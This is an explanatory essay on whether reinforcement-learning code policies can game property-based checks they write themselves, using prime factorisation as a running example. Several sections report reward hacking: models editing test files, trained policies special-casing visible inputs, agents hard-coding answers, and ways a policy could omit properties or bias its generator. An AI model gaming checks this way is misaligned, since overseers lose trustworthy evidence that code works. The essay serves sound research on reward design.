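# Whether reinforcement-learning policies can game property-based checks that they write themselves

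## What a property-based check is, and how it can pay a reward

Property-based testing checks a program against a general rule on many automatically generated inputs, without a list of known answers. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented it as a small tool for Haskell programmers. Most major programming languages now have libraries for it (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, *Property-Based Testing in Practice*).

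The same kind of check can also be used in training. Researchers use reinforcement learning to teach language models to write code. The model tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Any check that a computer can run unaided can supply the score. But if one model writes both the program and the check, it can earn a high score by writing either a good program or an easy check.

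### Example-based tests and the oracle problem

Most software tests are example-based. The developer picks an input, works out the right output, and writes a few lines of code that compare the program's answer with it. For example, one task in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, is to write a function that takes a whole number N of at least 2 and returns its prime factors in ascending order, each repeated as often as it divides N. An example-based test for this function could check that factorize(12) returns [2,2,3], because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses this task to motivate the Property-Generated Solver, a system in which one language-model agent writes code and another writes properties to check it.

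Before a test can compare a program's factorisation of 12 with the right answer, somebody has to know that the answer is [2,2,3]. Testers call whatever decides whether an output is right an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats the shortage of automatic oracles as the bottleneck in software testing. Tools for generating test inputs have existed for decades, but knowing what the program should do with those inputs is harder. The last resort is for a human to inspect the outputs one at a time. That is easy for 12, but for a six-digit number the tester must first factorise it, which is the job the program is meant to do.

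A few examples can also miss a plain mistake. Suppose a program lists each prime factor only once, so it returns [2,3] for 12 instead of [2,2,3]. He et al. give two sample answers with the task, [2,5] for 10 and [7] for 7. The faulty program gets both right because neither number has a repeated factor.

### The parts of a property-based test

A property is a true-or-false condition on a program's input and output that every correct program must meet. For a program that factorises a number N, one property is that the returned numbers multiply to N. Checking this requires multiplication but no knowledge of how to factorise.

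Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the formal version. Let f be the program, X the set of possible inputs, pre(x) the condition that makes an input valid, and P the property. The claim under test is then:

for all x in X: if pre(x), then P(x, f(x))

X usually contains too many inputs to test them all, so the test samples from it. The code that produces the sample is called the generator, and it should produce only valid inputs (for the HumanEval task, whole numbers from 2 to 1,000,000). The library supplies a runner, which draws an input, runs the program on it, checks the property and repeats. Both QuickCheck and Hypothesis, the main Python library, stop after 100 inputs by default. A single failing input, called a counterexample, refutes the claim, but 100 passes do not prove it.

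The strength of the evidence from 100 passes depends on the generator. The program that lists each prime once is correct whenever N has no repeated prime factor, which is true of about 61% of whole numbers. If the generator draws evenly from the full range, the chance that 100 draws all miss the fault is 0.61 to the hundredth power, or less than one in 10^21. If it draws only prime numbers, the test will never find the fault. Claessen and Hughes met a milder form of this problem when they tested inserting an element into an ordered list. Their test discarded random lists that were not in order, and short lists are in order far more often than long ones, so 43 of the 100 remaining cases were insertions into an empty list. In 30 interviews that Goldstein and colleagues held at the trading firm Jane Street, developers experienced in property-based testing reported difficulty convincing themselves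 that their generators exercised the property at all.

Random counterexamples tend to be larger and more complicated than necessary. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) shows a 31-node counterexample for a faulty operation on search trees, though a single node is enough to trigger the fault. Libraries therefore shrink the counterexamples they find. The runner tries smaller variants of the failing input, keeps any that still fail, and repeats until no smaller variant fails. The result is a local minimum, which may not be the smallest failing input. With the faulty factoriser, shrinking would ideally reduce a failing input of 48,600 to 4, for which the program returns [2]. Shrinking makes the program easier to repair but doesn't affect a reward that depends only on whether the program failed.

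There are several kinds of property, and two matter most here. A contract is a condition on the outcome of a single call, such as the product rule above. A metamorphic relation links the outputs of two or more runs on related inputs. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example sin(π − x) = sin(x), which a tester can check without knowing the correct value of sin(x). Similarly, the factors of 12 × 10 must be the factors of 12 and the factors of 10, merged in order. The faulty program violates this relation because it returns [2,3] for 12 and [2,5] for 10, which merge to [2,2,3,5], but returns [2,3,5] for 120.

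### Three properties that leave one answer

For factorisation, three contracts together settle the matter:

1. The product of the returned numbers equals N.
2. The list runs in non-decreasing order.
3. Every number in the list is prime.

He and colleagues state the product and order properties explicitly, and the wording of the task implies that every element must be prime. For N = 12, the list [2,3] fails because its product is 6, [3,2,2] fails because it is out of order, and [2,6] fails because 6 is not prime.

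For each N, only the correct list passes all three properties. By the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order of the factors. If the numbers in the list are all prime and multiply to N, they must therefore be the prime factors of N with the right repetitions, and the order property allows only one arrangement of them. The three properties are a full specification of what the program must do, although none of them contains a method for factorising. Checking them still takes some code, above all a routine that tests whether a number is prime, and a mistake in that code would make the check unreliable.

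Properties can fully determine the correct answer for some tasks besides factorisation, though not for all. Claessen and Hughes began with the function that reverses a list and observed that two laws characterise it uniquely. The first is that reversing a one-element list leaves it unchanged, and the second is that reversing two joined lists gives the reverse of the second list followed by the reverse of the first.

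### From a check to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It is a rule for producing outputs, which training adjusts towards higher reward.

1. The policy receives a task and writes several programs for it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a 2026 thesis, the number was eight per prompt.
2. The training system runs each program against the checks and gives it a score.
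3. An update to the policy's parameters makes the programs that scored well more probable and the others less so.
4. The cycle repeats with new tasks.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program issues the score instead of a human or a learned judge. The update usually needs a baseline to tell a good score from a bad one. GRPO, a recent family of methods, uses the average score of a group of samples as the baseline, as Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*. If two of eight programs pass, the average score is 0.25. The two that passed are 0.75 above it and the other six are 0.25 below, and the update makes each program more or less likely in proportion to that difference. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the group. The update uses only the scores, so it reinforces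 a program that passed for a bad reason as much as one that passed for a good reason.

With example-based tests the usual score is all or nothing. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) sets it at 1 if the program returns the expected output on every test input and at 0 otherwise, and adds the condition that makes this safe: the tests must be complete and their expected outputs trustworthy. The version for properties has the same shape. Let C be the program, P₁, P₂, … the properties and x₁, x₂, … the inputs from the generator. Then:

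R = 1 if every property Pₖ holds for (xᵢ, C(xᵢ)) on every generated input xᵢ, and R = 0 otherwise

The formula no longer includes expected outputs, so nobody has to work them out. The reward now depends on the properties and the generator instead of the answer key.

They can fail in two directions. A check is sound if no correct program fails it. An unsound check pays 0 for right answers and pushes the policy away from them. A sound check may still let wrong programs through, and its strength is the share of wrong programs that it rejects. Research on example-based tests makes the same pair of demands: *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) wants tests that the reference solution passes and that plausible wrong solutions fail. (The vocabulary is not uniform. For Barr and colleagues an oracle is "sound" if everything it accepts is correct,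 and "complete" if it accepts everything correct, so their completeness is the soundness defined above.)

Reward hacking is when a policy earns a high measured reward without producing the intended result. Published definitions differ slightly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) requires the true objective to fall while the trained reward rises. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) requires only a shortcut that meets a task's formal requirements but violates its purpose. The wider definition suits code better, since the true performance of a policy that could never factorise can't fall. It also doesn't require the model to intend the hack. A single wrong factoriser that passes the checks is a bug that the test missed. It becomes reward hacking when such passes earn reward and training makes them more frequent.

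Reward hacking is hard to detect during a training run because the true reward is normally unavailable for any single output. Researchers instead infer it from held-out tests or from reading samples afterwards. For factorisation, they could compare outputs with those of a trusted factoriser, but with a perfect oracle like that, they would not have needed properties in the first place.

### Who writes the properties

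The formula for R does not specify where the properties come from, but the policy's incentives depend heavily on their source. It helps to distinguish three arrangements.

With fixed properties, people or some other outside source set the rules before training begins, and the policy writes only programs. For example, a human could write the three factorisation rules once. The policy can then raise R only by changing C, though it may still find a program that satisfies the rules on the generated inputs and fails on others.

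A second model can write the checks. *Code-A1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one model to write code and another to write tests, though the tests are ordinary unit tests, not properties. Property-Generated Solver similarly divides the work between two agents but trains neither; the coding agent only receives feedback and tries again.

With self-written properties, the policy writes the program, the properties and often the generator, and R depends on all of them. The closest well-documented system, described in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses example-based tests. A single policy writes a batch of solutions and a batch of unit tests for each task, the system runs every solution against every test, and the results update the policy in both roles. Each task also has trusted tests that the policy did not write. Without such tests or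 a similar safeguard, a policy could raise R by improving C, loosening a property, or choosing inputs on which a bad program does well.

Language models can write properties worth checking. Maaz and colleagues ran an agent on 100 popular Python packages and reviewed 50 of its higher-ranked bug reports, of which 56% described valid bugs. Naziri and colleagues ran the same kind of agent on ten large programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. They filed 180 reports, from which maintainers have so far confirmed 65 new bugs. But in both studies the agent tested other people's code, and no training rewarded it for letting that code pass.

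Incentives can distort how agents write checks even without training. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) had coding agents write generators and improve them against numerical measures of test quality. It names reward hacking as one of the crucial problems, because an agent could optimise the measure while neglecting the ability to find bugs, which the measure was meant to represent. Those agents gained nothing from the program passing, whereas a policy that writes its own properties is rewarded when its program passes them. The dispute is whether, in this second arrangement, a rule that must hold for every correct program is any harder to game than a list of expected answers.

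## The argument that properties are harder to game than example tests

The case for properties starts from a failure that He and colleagues call the "cycle of self-deception". A model misreads a task and writes a faulty program, then writes a test that shares the misreading, and the program passes. They propose properties as the way out. They had honest mistakes in mind, but the argument extends naturally to a policy that earns reward when its program passes. In full it has four premises:

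1. An example-based test contains an expected output, so whoever writes the test can set that output to match faulty code.
2. A property contains no expected output, so that route is closed.
3. A property-based test runs on many fresh inputs, so special-casing fails: a program can't pass by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers.
4. Stating a property takes simpler reasoning than solving the task, so the property is less likely to repeat the solver's mistake.

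If all four hold, a policy that writes its own properties has fewer ways to earn reward for a wrong program than a policy that writes its own examples.

### Choosing an output and choosing a condition

Suppose a policy wrongly treats factorisation as listing each prime once. It writes a program that returns [2,3] for 12, and the same mistake leads it to write the test factorize(12) == [2,3], which the program passes. A policy could also produce this test without that mistake, by running its program and copying the output into the test. In both cases the wrong program earns the full reward, and a correct program, which returns [2,2,3], scores 0.

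Models do tamper with tests when they can. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, programming-contest problems with a test file it could edit, and told it that its only goal was to make the tests pass. The model took a shortcut in 593 of 3,040 attempts (19.5%), and in 570 of those it edited the tests. Nobody had trained it to do so. Some edits emptied the test file and others altered expected outputs, so they support premise 1 only loosely. The edits were also clumsy. In a similar batch with a more permissive prompt, only 333 of 2,478 shortcuts got a wrong program past the visible tests.

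The product rule rejects [2,3], and the policy cannot make this kind of edit to it because the rule contains no expected answer to change.

That is true of the product rule but not of every property. An example-based test is itself a degenerate property, since "if N is 12, the output is [2,3]" is a true-or-false condition on input and output. A property can also compute an expected output by running a second program. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the same paper, describes a task on which the first solution used a clever but flawed optimisation. The check compared that solution with a direct simulation on small inputs and exposed the flaw. If a policy under training wrote the second program, it could repeat the flaw there. Premise 2 therefore holds only for properties that neither store an answer nor compute one, and banning the rest would deprive the designer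 of some very powerful checks.

The main objection to premise 2 still holds under such a ban, because a policy that can't choose an output can still choose which conditions to check. The program that returns [2,3] earns no reward if all three factorisation rules are checked. The policy can't change what the product rule requires, but it can leave that rule out. The program then passes, because 2 and 3 are in order and both are prime. Every correct factoriser also satisfies the two remaining rules, so a reviewer who looked only for false statements would find none.

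The best reply is that omitting a property does less harm than giving a false answer in an example. Suppose a group of eight programs for the task contains six correct ones and two faulty ones. Scored with the false example, the faulty programs get 1 and the correct ones get 0, so the update moves the policy towards the fault. Scored with the two remaining rules, all eight get 1, so the policy learns nothing from the group. A designer who has a program known to be wrong can also expose an omission easily by running the check on it, since the check should fail it.

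I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it assumes that all eight programs face the same properties.

When the policy writes separate properties for each program, the same faulty program scores 1 with lax properties and 0 with strict ones, so the training update favours lax properties.

### Fresh inputs and special-casing

An example-based test suite is a short, fixed list that a program can store. A factorisation program that returns [2,5] for 10, [7] for 7 and an empty list for everything else passes both sample tests that He and colleagues show for the task. It would pass a property-based test that draws 100 numbers from 2 to 1,000,000 only if every draw were 10 or 7.

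Reward can strongly push a policy towards programs of this sort. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 120 steps on 200 contest problems. The policy could not edit the tests this time, but it could read them, including the expected outputs, and it received a reward of 1 for a program that passed them. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the policy on 60 problems outside the training set. A second language model judged whether each passing program was honest, and 12 hidden tests per problem checked whether it worked on other inputs.

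In the runs with no penalty for shortcuts, 82% to 91% of the passes on these new problems came from programs that cheated by printing stored outputs or special-casing the visible inputs. Honest programs that also passed the hidden tests made up only 3% to 6% of attempts. The difficulty of the problems doesn't explain why this share was so low, because the share was 16% to 17% in runs with a strong penalty for shortcuts.

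The prompt stated that a program which recognises the example inputs and prints the expected outputs counts as a success. When Jiang and colleagues removed that statement, the untrained model took shortcuts in 37 of 4,000 attempts, or 0.9%, down from 22%. The training runs therefore show how strongly reward reinforces special-casing once a policy has tried it, but they are poor evidence of how often a policy would try it without being told that it counts as a success.

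The best support for premise 3 comes from attempts that the same researchers collected before training. Among those with read-only tests, 16,340 shortcut programs passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, while 150 passed both, so the hidden tests caught about 99% of the shortcuts that had worked. The hidden tests were ordinary examples with trusted outputs, however, so this result supports using unseen inputs rather than properties as such. Properties make unseen inputs easier to supply, since adding one takes almost no effort when nobody has to work out the output.

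This advantage depends on the policy not controlling the generator. A policy that writes the generator can have it draw only 7 and 10, and then the program with two stored answers passes all 100 times. A less obvious generator that draws only primes would hide the dropped factors just as well.

A designer can answer this objection by not letting the policy write the generator. The task already specifies the range of valid inputs, so the training system can draw numbers from it without knowing how to factorise any of them. For factorisation, this fully restores premise 3. It is harder for inputs with more structure. He and colleagues report that simple random inputs tend to reach only the shallow parts of a program's logic, which is why they had a language model write the inputs. The generator the designer trusts may therefore be weaker than one the policy could write. A training system could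 run both, because extra valid inputs from the policy can only make the check stricter.

A program that guesses well can pass tests even when their inputs come from a trusted source. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) ran commercial coding agents on 154 hard contest problems and held back up to ten tests for each. One program by Claude Code, running the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, used exhaustive search for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0. In three cases, a heuristic from this agent also passed the held-out tests because the problem's test inputs were badly distributed. These heuristics did not rely on stored answers, so testing them on new inputs did not expose them.

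The four premises leave out another point in favour of properties, which comes from the same benchmark. Nine of its problems had faulty tests, and several of these tests accepted only one of many valid answers. One problem asks for any pair of whole numbers that meets a stated condition, but for the input 1 the test accepts only (20250126, 1). A program that solves the problem as stated has almost no chance of producing that pair. On the nine problems, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI twice, whereas on the other 145 no agent did so in more than 2.1% of cases. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but a property that checked the pair against the stated condition would accept every right answer and remove the reason to hard-code one.

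### Whether a property is easier to get right

To factorise 12, a program must keep dividing by 2 until the result is odd. The faulty solver moves on to 3 too soon. The product rule needs one multiplication and no loop, so a model can write it correctly even if it makes a mistake in the solver's loop.

Premise 4 is less convincing when the model misreads the task. If it misreads the task as listing each prime only once, it can write the same error into a property, such as "no number occurs twice in the list." The wrong output [2,3] satisfies this property, and the correct output [2,2,3] violates it. Simpler reasoning protects much less against misunderstanding the program's purpose than against mistakes in method.

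The fullest test of the premise is Property-Generated Solver, the system that He and colleagues built around it. A Generator agent writes a program from the task description. A Tester agent then does the following:

1. It writes up to five properties and turns them into checking code.
2. It filters the checks against known evidence. A check must accept every correct input-output pair in the task's public tests, and it should reject wrong outputs that earlier versions of the program produced.
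3. It writes a script that produces 20 further inputs.
4. After the program has run on these inputs and the public tests, it picks the shortest input that caused a failure and sends it to the Generator, together with the wrong output and the violated property.

The Generator revises the program, and the cycle repeats up to five times. The two agents are less separate than described, because one language model usually acts as both and the prompt for writing the checks includes the candidate program.

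He et al. evaluated Property-Generated Solver with three models on HumanEval (164 short problems), MBPP (about 500 entry-level problems) and LiveCodeBench (880 contest problems). They report relative gains of 23.1% to 37.3% over earlier test-driven methods, which also feed test results back to the model. These percentages apply to problems that the model finds hard to solve directly, and they look larger than the differences in overall scores. On HumanEval, for example, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 76.2% of problems unaided, 86.6% with the best earlier method and 89.0% with Property-Generated Solver. The earlier method repaired 43.7% of the problems the model had first failed, and Property-Generated Solver repaired 53.8%, a relative gain of 23.1%. Across all three benchmarks, its lead over the best earlier method in problems solved was 1.3 to 6.8 percentage points.

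The figures on the checks themselves are more useful for premise 4. Both versions of the paper compare how often a model solved a LiveCodeBench problem on the first attempt with how often it wrote a correct check for one. The revision counts a check as correct if it distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones.

| Difficulty | DeepSeek-Coder-V2: program | DeepSeek-Coder-V2: check | DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B: program | DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B: check | DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B: check after filtering |
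|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.4% | 82.4% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Medium | 17.5% | 62.8% | 67.6% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Hard | 1.1% | 48.9% | 32.4% | 76.5% | 88.2% |

The stronger model was tested on 100 problems, of which it solved 63 and wrote a correct unfiltered check for 87. Premise 4 depends on whether the bad checks fell on the same problems as the bad programs, which can't be determined from these totals. But even if all 13 bad checks fell among the 37 unsolved problems, the model still wrote a correct check for 24 problems it failed to solve. This supports the claim that checking is easier than solving. The results for the weaker model give less support, since about half its checks on hard problems were wrong.

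Neither version reports how often the models predicted expected outputs correctly. He et al. cite other work to argue that predicting an output can be harder than writing the program, but they didn't measure output prediction alongside the properties. This matters because the argument compares properties with example-based tests, and the writer of an example can pick an easy input. Working out the factors of 12 by hand, for instance, is much simpler than writing a general factoriser. The figures show that checks are easier to get right than programs, but not whether they are easier to get right than a few small examples.

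An older paper is less encouraging. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 could write correct property-based tests for 21% of the properties that could be extracted from the documentation of software libraries. GPT-4 is long out of date, and covering every documented property is harder than writing one working check per problem. Still, the result suggests that we shouldn't assume properties are generally easy to write.

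The filtering step contributes more to the improvement than the premise suggests. In the revised paper, He and colleagues add the parts of the system one at a time on LiveCodeBench. Switching from input-output feedback to properties raised the share of solved problems by 1.3 percentage points, and filtering those properties against the public tests raised it by another 3.1. More than two-thirds of the combined gain therefore appeared only once the system used the public tests, which the Tester did not write.

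How well an anchor works depends on the cases it contains. In He and colleagues' example, the public tests for factorisation cover only 10 and 7. Neither has a repeated factor, so the false property "no number occurs twice" passes the filter. The faulty program also answers both inputs correctly, so the public tests yield no wrong output for testing the property's sensitivity.

He and colleagues trained no model in these experiments, so the Tester received no reward when a program passed, and no update made it more likely to write lenient properties. Their results therefore test premise 4, on honest mistakes, and provide no evidence that properties resist optimisation. Part of the improvement also came from the wording of the feedback. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, showing a model its failure as a wrong output raised the success rate from 28.1% to 32.0%, and describing the same failure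 as a violated property raised it to 36.2%. A reward of 0 or 1 carries none of that information. He and colleagues acknowledge that trivial properties would limit the benefits of their method. A policy rewarded for passing its own checks has an incentive to write such properties, which their Tester did not have.

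## How a correct property can still accept a wrong program

A property is sound if every correct program satisfies it, but wrong programs may satisfy it too. For factorisation, "the output is a list of whole numbers" is sound, and so is the product rule (the factors must multiply to the input). The product rule rejects [2,3] for 12, while the list property rejects only programs that crash or return something of the wrong type. The list property is vacuous, meaning that all or nearly all programs satisfy it.

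Adding a sound property to a check never makes it reject a correct program, and may make it reject more wrong ones. A careful writer can therefore keep adding sound properties until only correct programs pass, as with the three factorisation rules. But a pass doesn't show whether the check was strong or weak, so a writer who stops too early can't tell from the result.

### Weak checks for factorisation

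Every check in this table is sound, and every one accepts a wrong program however many inputs it runs on.

| Properties checked | Inputs | Wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Order, all prime | Any N | Returns [] for every N |
| Product, order | Any N | Returns [N] |
| Product, all prime | Any N | Returns the right factors in the wrong order |
| Product, order, all prime | Only primes | Returns [N] |
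| Factors of a × b are the factors of a and of b, merged | Any a and b | Returns [] for every N |
| factorize(N) equals factorize(N) | Any N | Any program that gives the same answer twice |

The empty list passes the first check because it contains no number that could be out of order or fail to be prime, so the program doesn't even have to read its input. Returning [N] takes hardly more effort, and only the primality rule would reject it. The program in the third row still has to find the prime factors, and anyone who uses it can sort them afterwards. The number of properties in a check is a poor guide to its strength, because leaving out the order rule does little harm, while leaving out either of the other two lets a program pass without factoring N.

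Naziri and colleagues illustrate property-based testing with a check that a sorted list is in order, and point out that a sorting program that drops elements can still pass. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a program, which loses every element equal to the one it uses to split the list. The paper catches this bug by adding a second property, that the output contains each element as many times as the input does.

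The merge relation can also accept a wrong program, because it determines the output for every composite number from the outputs for its prime factors but doesn't check the outputs for primes themselves. A program that returns [] for every N therefore passes. So does a program that gives the correct factors but writes 3 in place of each 2. It returns [3,3,3] for 12 and [3,5] for 10, and these merge to [3,3,3,3,5], which is its answer for 120.

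The merge relation has no condition on primes, but the check in the fourth row adds one. On a prime p, the three contracts accept only [p]. When they are combined with the merge relation on all inputs, only the correct factoriser can pass, although each check alone accepts a program that does no work. Judging the strength of a property therefore requires knowing what else is in the check.

The mistake in the last row is easy to make in a less obvious form. Suppose a library has a function count_factors(N) that calls factorize(N) and counts the results. The property "factorize(N) has count_factors(N) elements" looks like a real test. But if factorize drops repeated factors, it returns [2,3] for 12, count_factors returns 2, and the test passes. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) analyses this defect, in which the faulty component produces both sides of the comparison. Formal definitions of vacuity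 don't catch it, because they test whether replacing part of the formula with "false" would change the verdict, and here it would.

Metamorphic relations also compare a program with itself, yet many of them detect faults. They run the program on different inputs, so they miss a fault only if it distorts both sides in matching ways. Dropping repeated factors distorts the two sides differently, so the merge relation catches it, whereas comparing two answers for the same N cannot reveal it.

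Language models sometimes write properties that rule out very little when asked for tests. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 tested a slow Fibonacci function with the property that its results are non-negative. A function that always returned 0 would pass. The test caught the slowness only because its generator went up to the 100th Fibonacci number and the function timed out.

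### How many inputs a fault can survive

A full specification can also pass a wrong program, if the generator happens not to draw an input that exposes the fault. Let p be the probability that one draw exposes it. The probability that n independent draws all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The program that drops repeated factors is right only on whole numbers with no repeated prime factor. Their share is 6/π², or about 0.608, which is the product of the chances that a random number is not divisible by the square of each prime (3/4 × 8/9 × 24/25 × …). So p is about 0.39, and ten draws are usually enough to catch the fault, since they all miss it with probability 0.608¹⁰, or about 0.7%.

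Another mistake is much harder to find. A common way to factorise N is to divide out each d for which d² ≤ N and then add whatever remains as the last factor. If the programmer writes d² < N instead, the program fails only when N is the square of a prime, returning [9] for 9 and [25] for 25. There are 168 primes below 1,000, so only 168 of the 999,999 valid inputs expose the mistake.

A test that makes 100 uniform random draws from the full range misses the fault 98.3% of the time. The properties are correct, since the primality rule would reject [9] if the test drew an input that produced it. To have a 95% chance of catching a rare fault that each draw triggers with probability p, a test needs about 3/p draws, which is roughly 17,800 here.

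A smaller range would catch this fault far more often. Between 2 and 100 there are four squares of primes (4, 9, 25 and 49), and 100 draws miss all of them only 1.6% of the time. But a generator limited to that range could never expose a fault that appears only for larger numbers. The best range depends on the fault, which the person choosing the range doesn't know.

If a program fails on one input in a million, a test of 100 random inputs misses the fault 99.99% of the time, and a test of a million random inputs still misses it 37% of the time. For this task, a computer could instead try every N up to 1,000,000, but it couldn't try every possible list, text or program.

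Tanaka and colleagues show, in a small sample, how generators fail in practice. They took 16 reference solutions from HumanEval that fail on unusual inputs and had Claude Sonnet 4 write property-based tests for each. The tests caught 11 and missed five, in each case because they never generated the inputs that trigger the bug. One function fails when a number is zero or negative, but every test drew numbers from 1 upwards. Another mishandles two spaces at the end of a text, which the generator never produced. Two more fail only on very large integers, and the tests stopped at 1,000. For the fifth, the tests left out one combination of boundary values.

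### Measuring strength with deliberately broken programs

Nobody can list all the wrong programs for a task, so testers estimate a check's strength from a sample. In mutation testing, they make a small deliberate change to a correct program, such as replacing d² ≤ N with d² < N, and run the test on the result, called a mutant. The test "kills" the mutant if it fails; otherwise the mutant survives. Mutation testing is less common than its usefulness would suggest. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* cites interviews in which 7 of 30 practitioners said they used it to check that a property is real, and 8 said they looked at examples.

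Vikram and colleagues adapted the idea to properties in the 2023 paper that reported GPT-4's 21%. They measured three things:

- **Validity.** The test runs 1,000 times without a runtime error.
- **Soundness.** In those runs, no assertion fails on the real library function, which they presume to be correct.
- **Property coverage.** The test notices when a function violates a property stated in its documentation.

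For the third measure, they changed a function's output instead of its code. If f is the correct function, a property mutant is

f′(x) = mut(f(x))

where mut alters the output so that it violates one chosen property. For factorisation, mut could delete the last factor to break the product rule or reverse the list to break the order rule. A test covers a property if it kills at least one of that property's mutants. This takes a suitable generator as well as a suitable assertion. Reversing the factors of a prime changes nothing, so a test that draws only primes can't kill the reversing mutant even if it checks the order.

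GPT-4 extracted five properties for each of 40 library functions, 200 in all, and wrote up to five mutants for each property. Valid and sound tests killed between 44% and 80% of the mutants, depending on the model and the prompt. GPT-4's best set of tests covered 21% of the 200 properties. This figure understates the strength of the sound tests, because only 42% of the test functions in that set were both valid and sound, and the rest could not count towards coverage.

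Property mutants are a lenient standard for judging generators. About 92% of the numbers up to 1,000,000 have at least two different prime factors, so a single random draw nearly always exposes the mutant that reverses the list of factors. A single draw has only a 0.017% chance of exposing the d² < N mutant. A test could cover every documented property and still miss most faults that affect only a few inputs.

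Some surviving mutants are correct programs. If a change affects only inputs that the task excludes, such as negative numbers for a factoriser, a sound test should accept the mutant. Testers call these equivalent mutants, and they make a low mutation score ambiguous. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a language model wrote the mutants, and one researcher inspected 65 that had survived an extended set of tests. Only 9 were equivalent, and 49 contained serious bugs on unusual inputs, so at least in that sample, a surviving mutant usually revealed a real gap in the tests.

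Mutation testing also needs a correct program to start from. Researchers have one when they study an established library, but a policy in training may have only its own attempt, which is a poor substitute because it may be buggy. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when a model wrote tests from buggy code, the share of that code the tests executed correlated only weakly with whether they exposed the bug. A test can run every line of a faulty factoriser and still pass because it expects the wrong output.

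### How strong the checks of current models are

Researchers who hunt for bugs in real software can measure how often a reported failure is genuine, but not how many bugs the tests missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Jing and colleagues solved this by planting 365 bugs in a benchmark of 100 problems built on 40 Python libraries. An agent gets the faulty library and its documentation, and must write property-based tests. A bug counts as found only if some test fails while the bug is present and passes once the researchers remove it, so a test that fails because its property is false doesn't count.

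The bugs were chosen so that generic random inputs would almost never trigger them, although the library's default generators do trigger some of the easiest ones. Each bug also had to be one that the library's existing tests missed. The harder ones require an input that meets several conditions at once, or a particular sequence of calls.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the planted bugs and missed about one in six, even though it had the documentation. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer and larger model, found 81.2%, and the weakest of the nine models found 42.1%. Averaged over the eight models in the main experiment, the share of bugs found fell from 66% on the easiest class to 51% on the hardest. These results are much better than GPT-4's, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

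No model reliably found either of two bugs. One is in a two-way dictionary, where updating a non-empty dictionary with another of the same kind replaces the contents instead of merging them. About 70% of random inputs expose the bug once a test makes that call, but the agents rarely wrote a test that did. The other bug appears only when a configuration file splits one table into three or more sections with other tables in between. A test that reads the file and writes it back can catch this bug, but its generator almost never builds such a file.

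Poor generators were a more frequent problem than under-specified properties. Jing and colleagues sampled 160 failures from the property-based runs and classified them with a rule-based program. In 31%, the agent had told the testing library to discard inputs that would have triggered the bug. For example, Sonnet 4.6 excluded inputs with two equal values from a test where only equal values would reveal the fault. In another 31%, the generator's range did not include the inputs that trigger the fault. In about 14%, the test used the faulty library itself to determine the correct output. The program classified only one of the 160 failures as an under-specified property.

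That last number probably makes the properties look better than they were. The classification had no category for features the agent never tested, so an omission like the one in the two-way dictionary had to go under another label. Still, these agents were trying to find bugs, and most of their failures came from the inputs, which a reader who inspects only the assertions would not check.

The benchmark also allows a comparison with example-based tests. In a second condition, the same models were asked to write a failing test of any kind, and none used the property-based library.

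| Model | Bugs found with example-based tests | Bugs found with property-based tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The large gain for Opus 4.8 is weak evidence about the effect of properties, because the property-based prompt also told it to cover the whole specification. Under the open-ended request, it typically wrote two tests and stopped after exposing one bug. For Grok 4.1 Fast, switching to properties made the tests weaker, even though Jing and colleagues had selected the bugs to suit property-based testing.

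Other comparisons don't show that properties are stronger either. In Tanaka and colleagues' study, example-based tests written by the same model also caught 11 of the 16 faulty programs, and the two kinds together caught 13. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* cites a study by Ravi and Coblenz of 40 Python projects, in which the existing unit tests found 1,365 of 1,610 detected mutations and the property-based tests found 467. Those totals can't show which kind is stronger per test without the number of tests of each kind. Ordinary tests written by language models are often weak too. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), between 41% and 70% of the generated tests, depending on the library, could not trigger the fault the researchers had injected.

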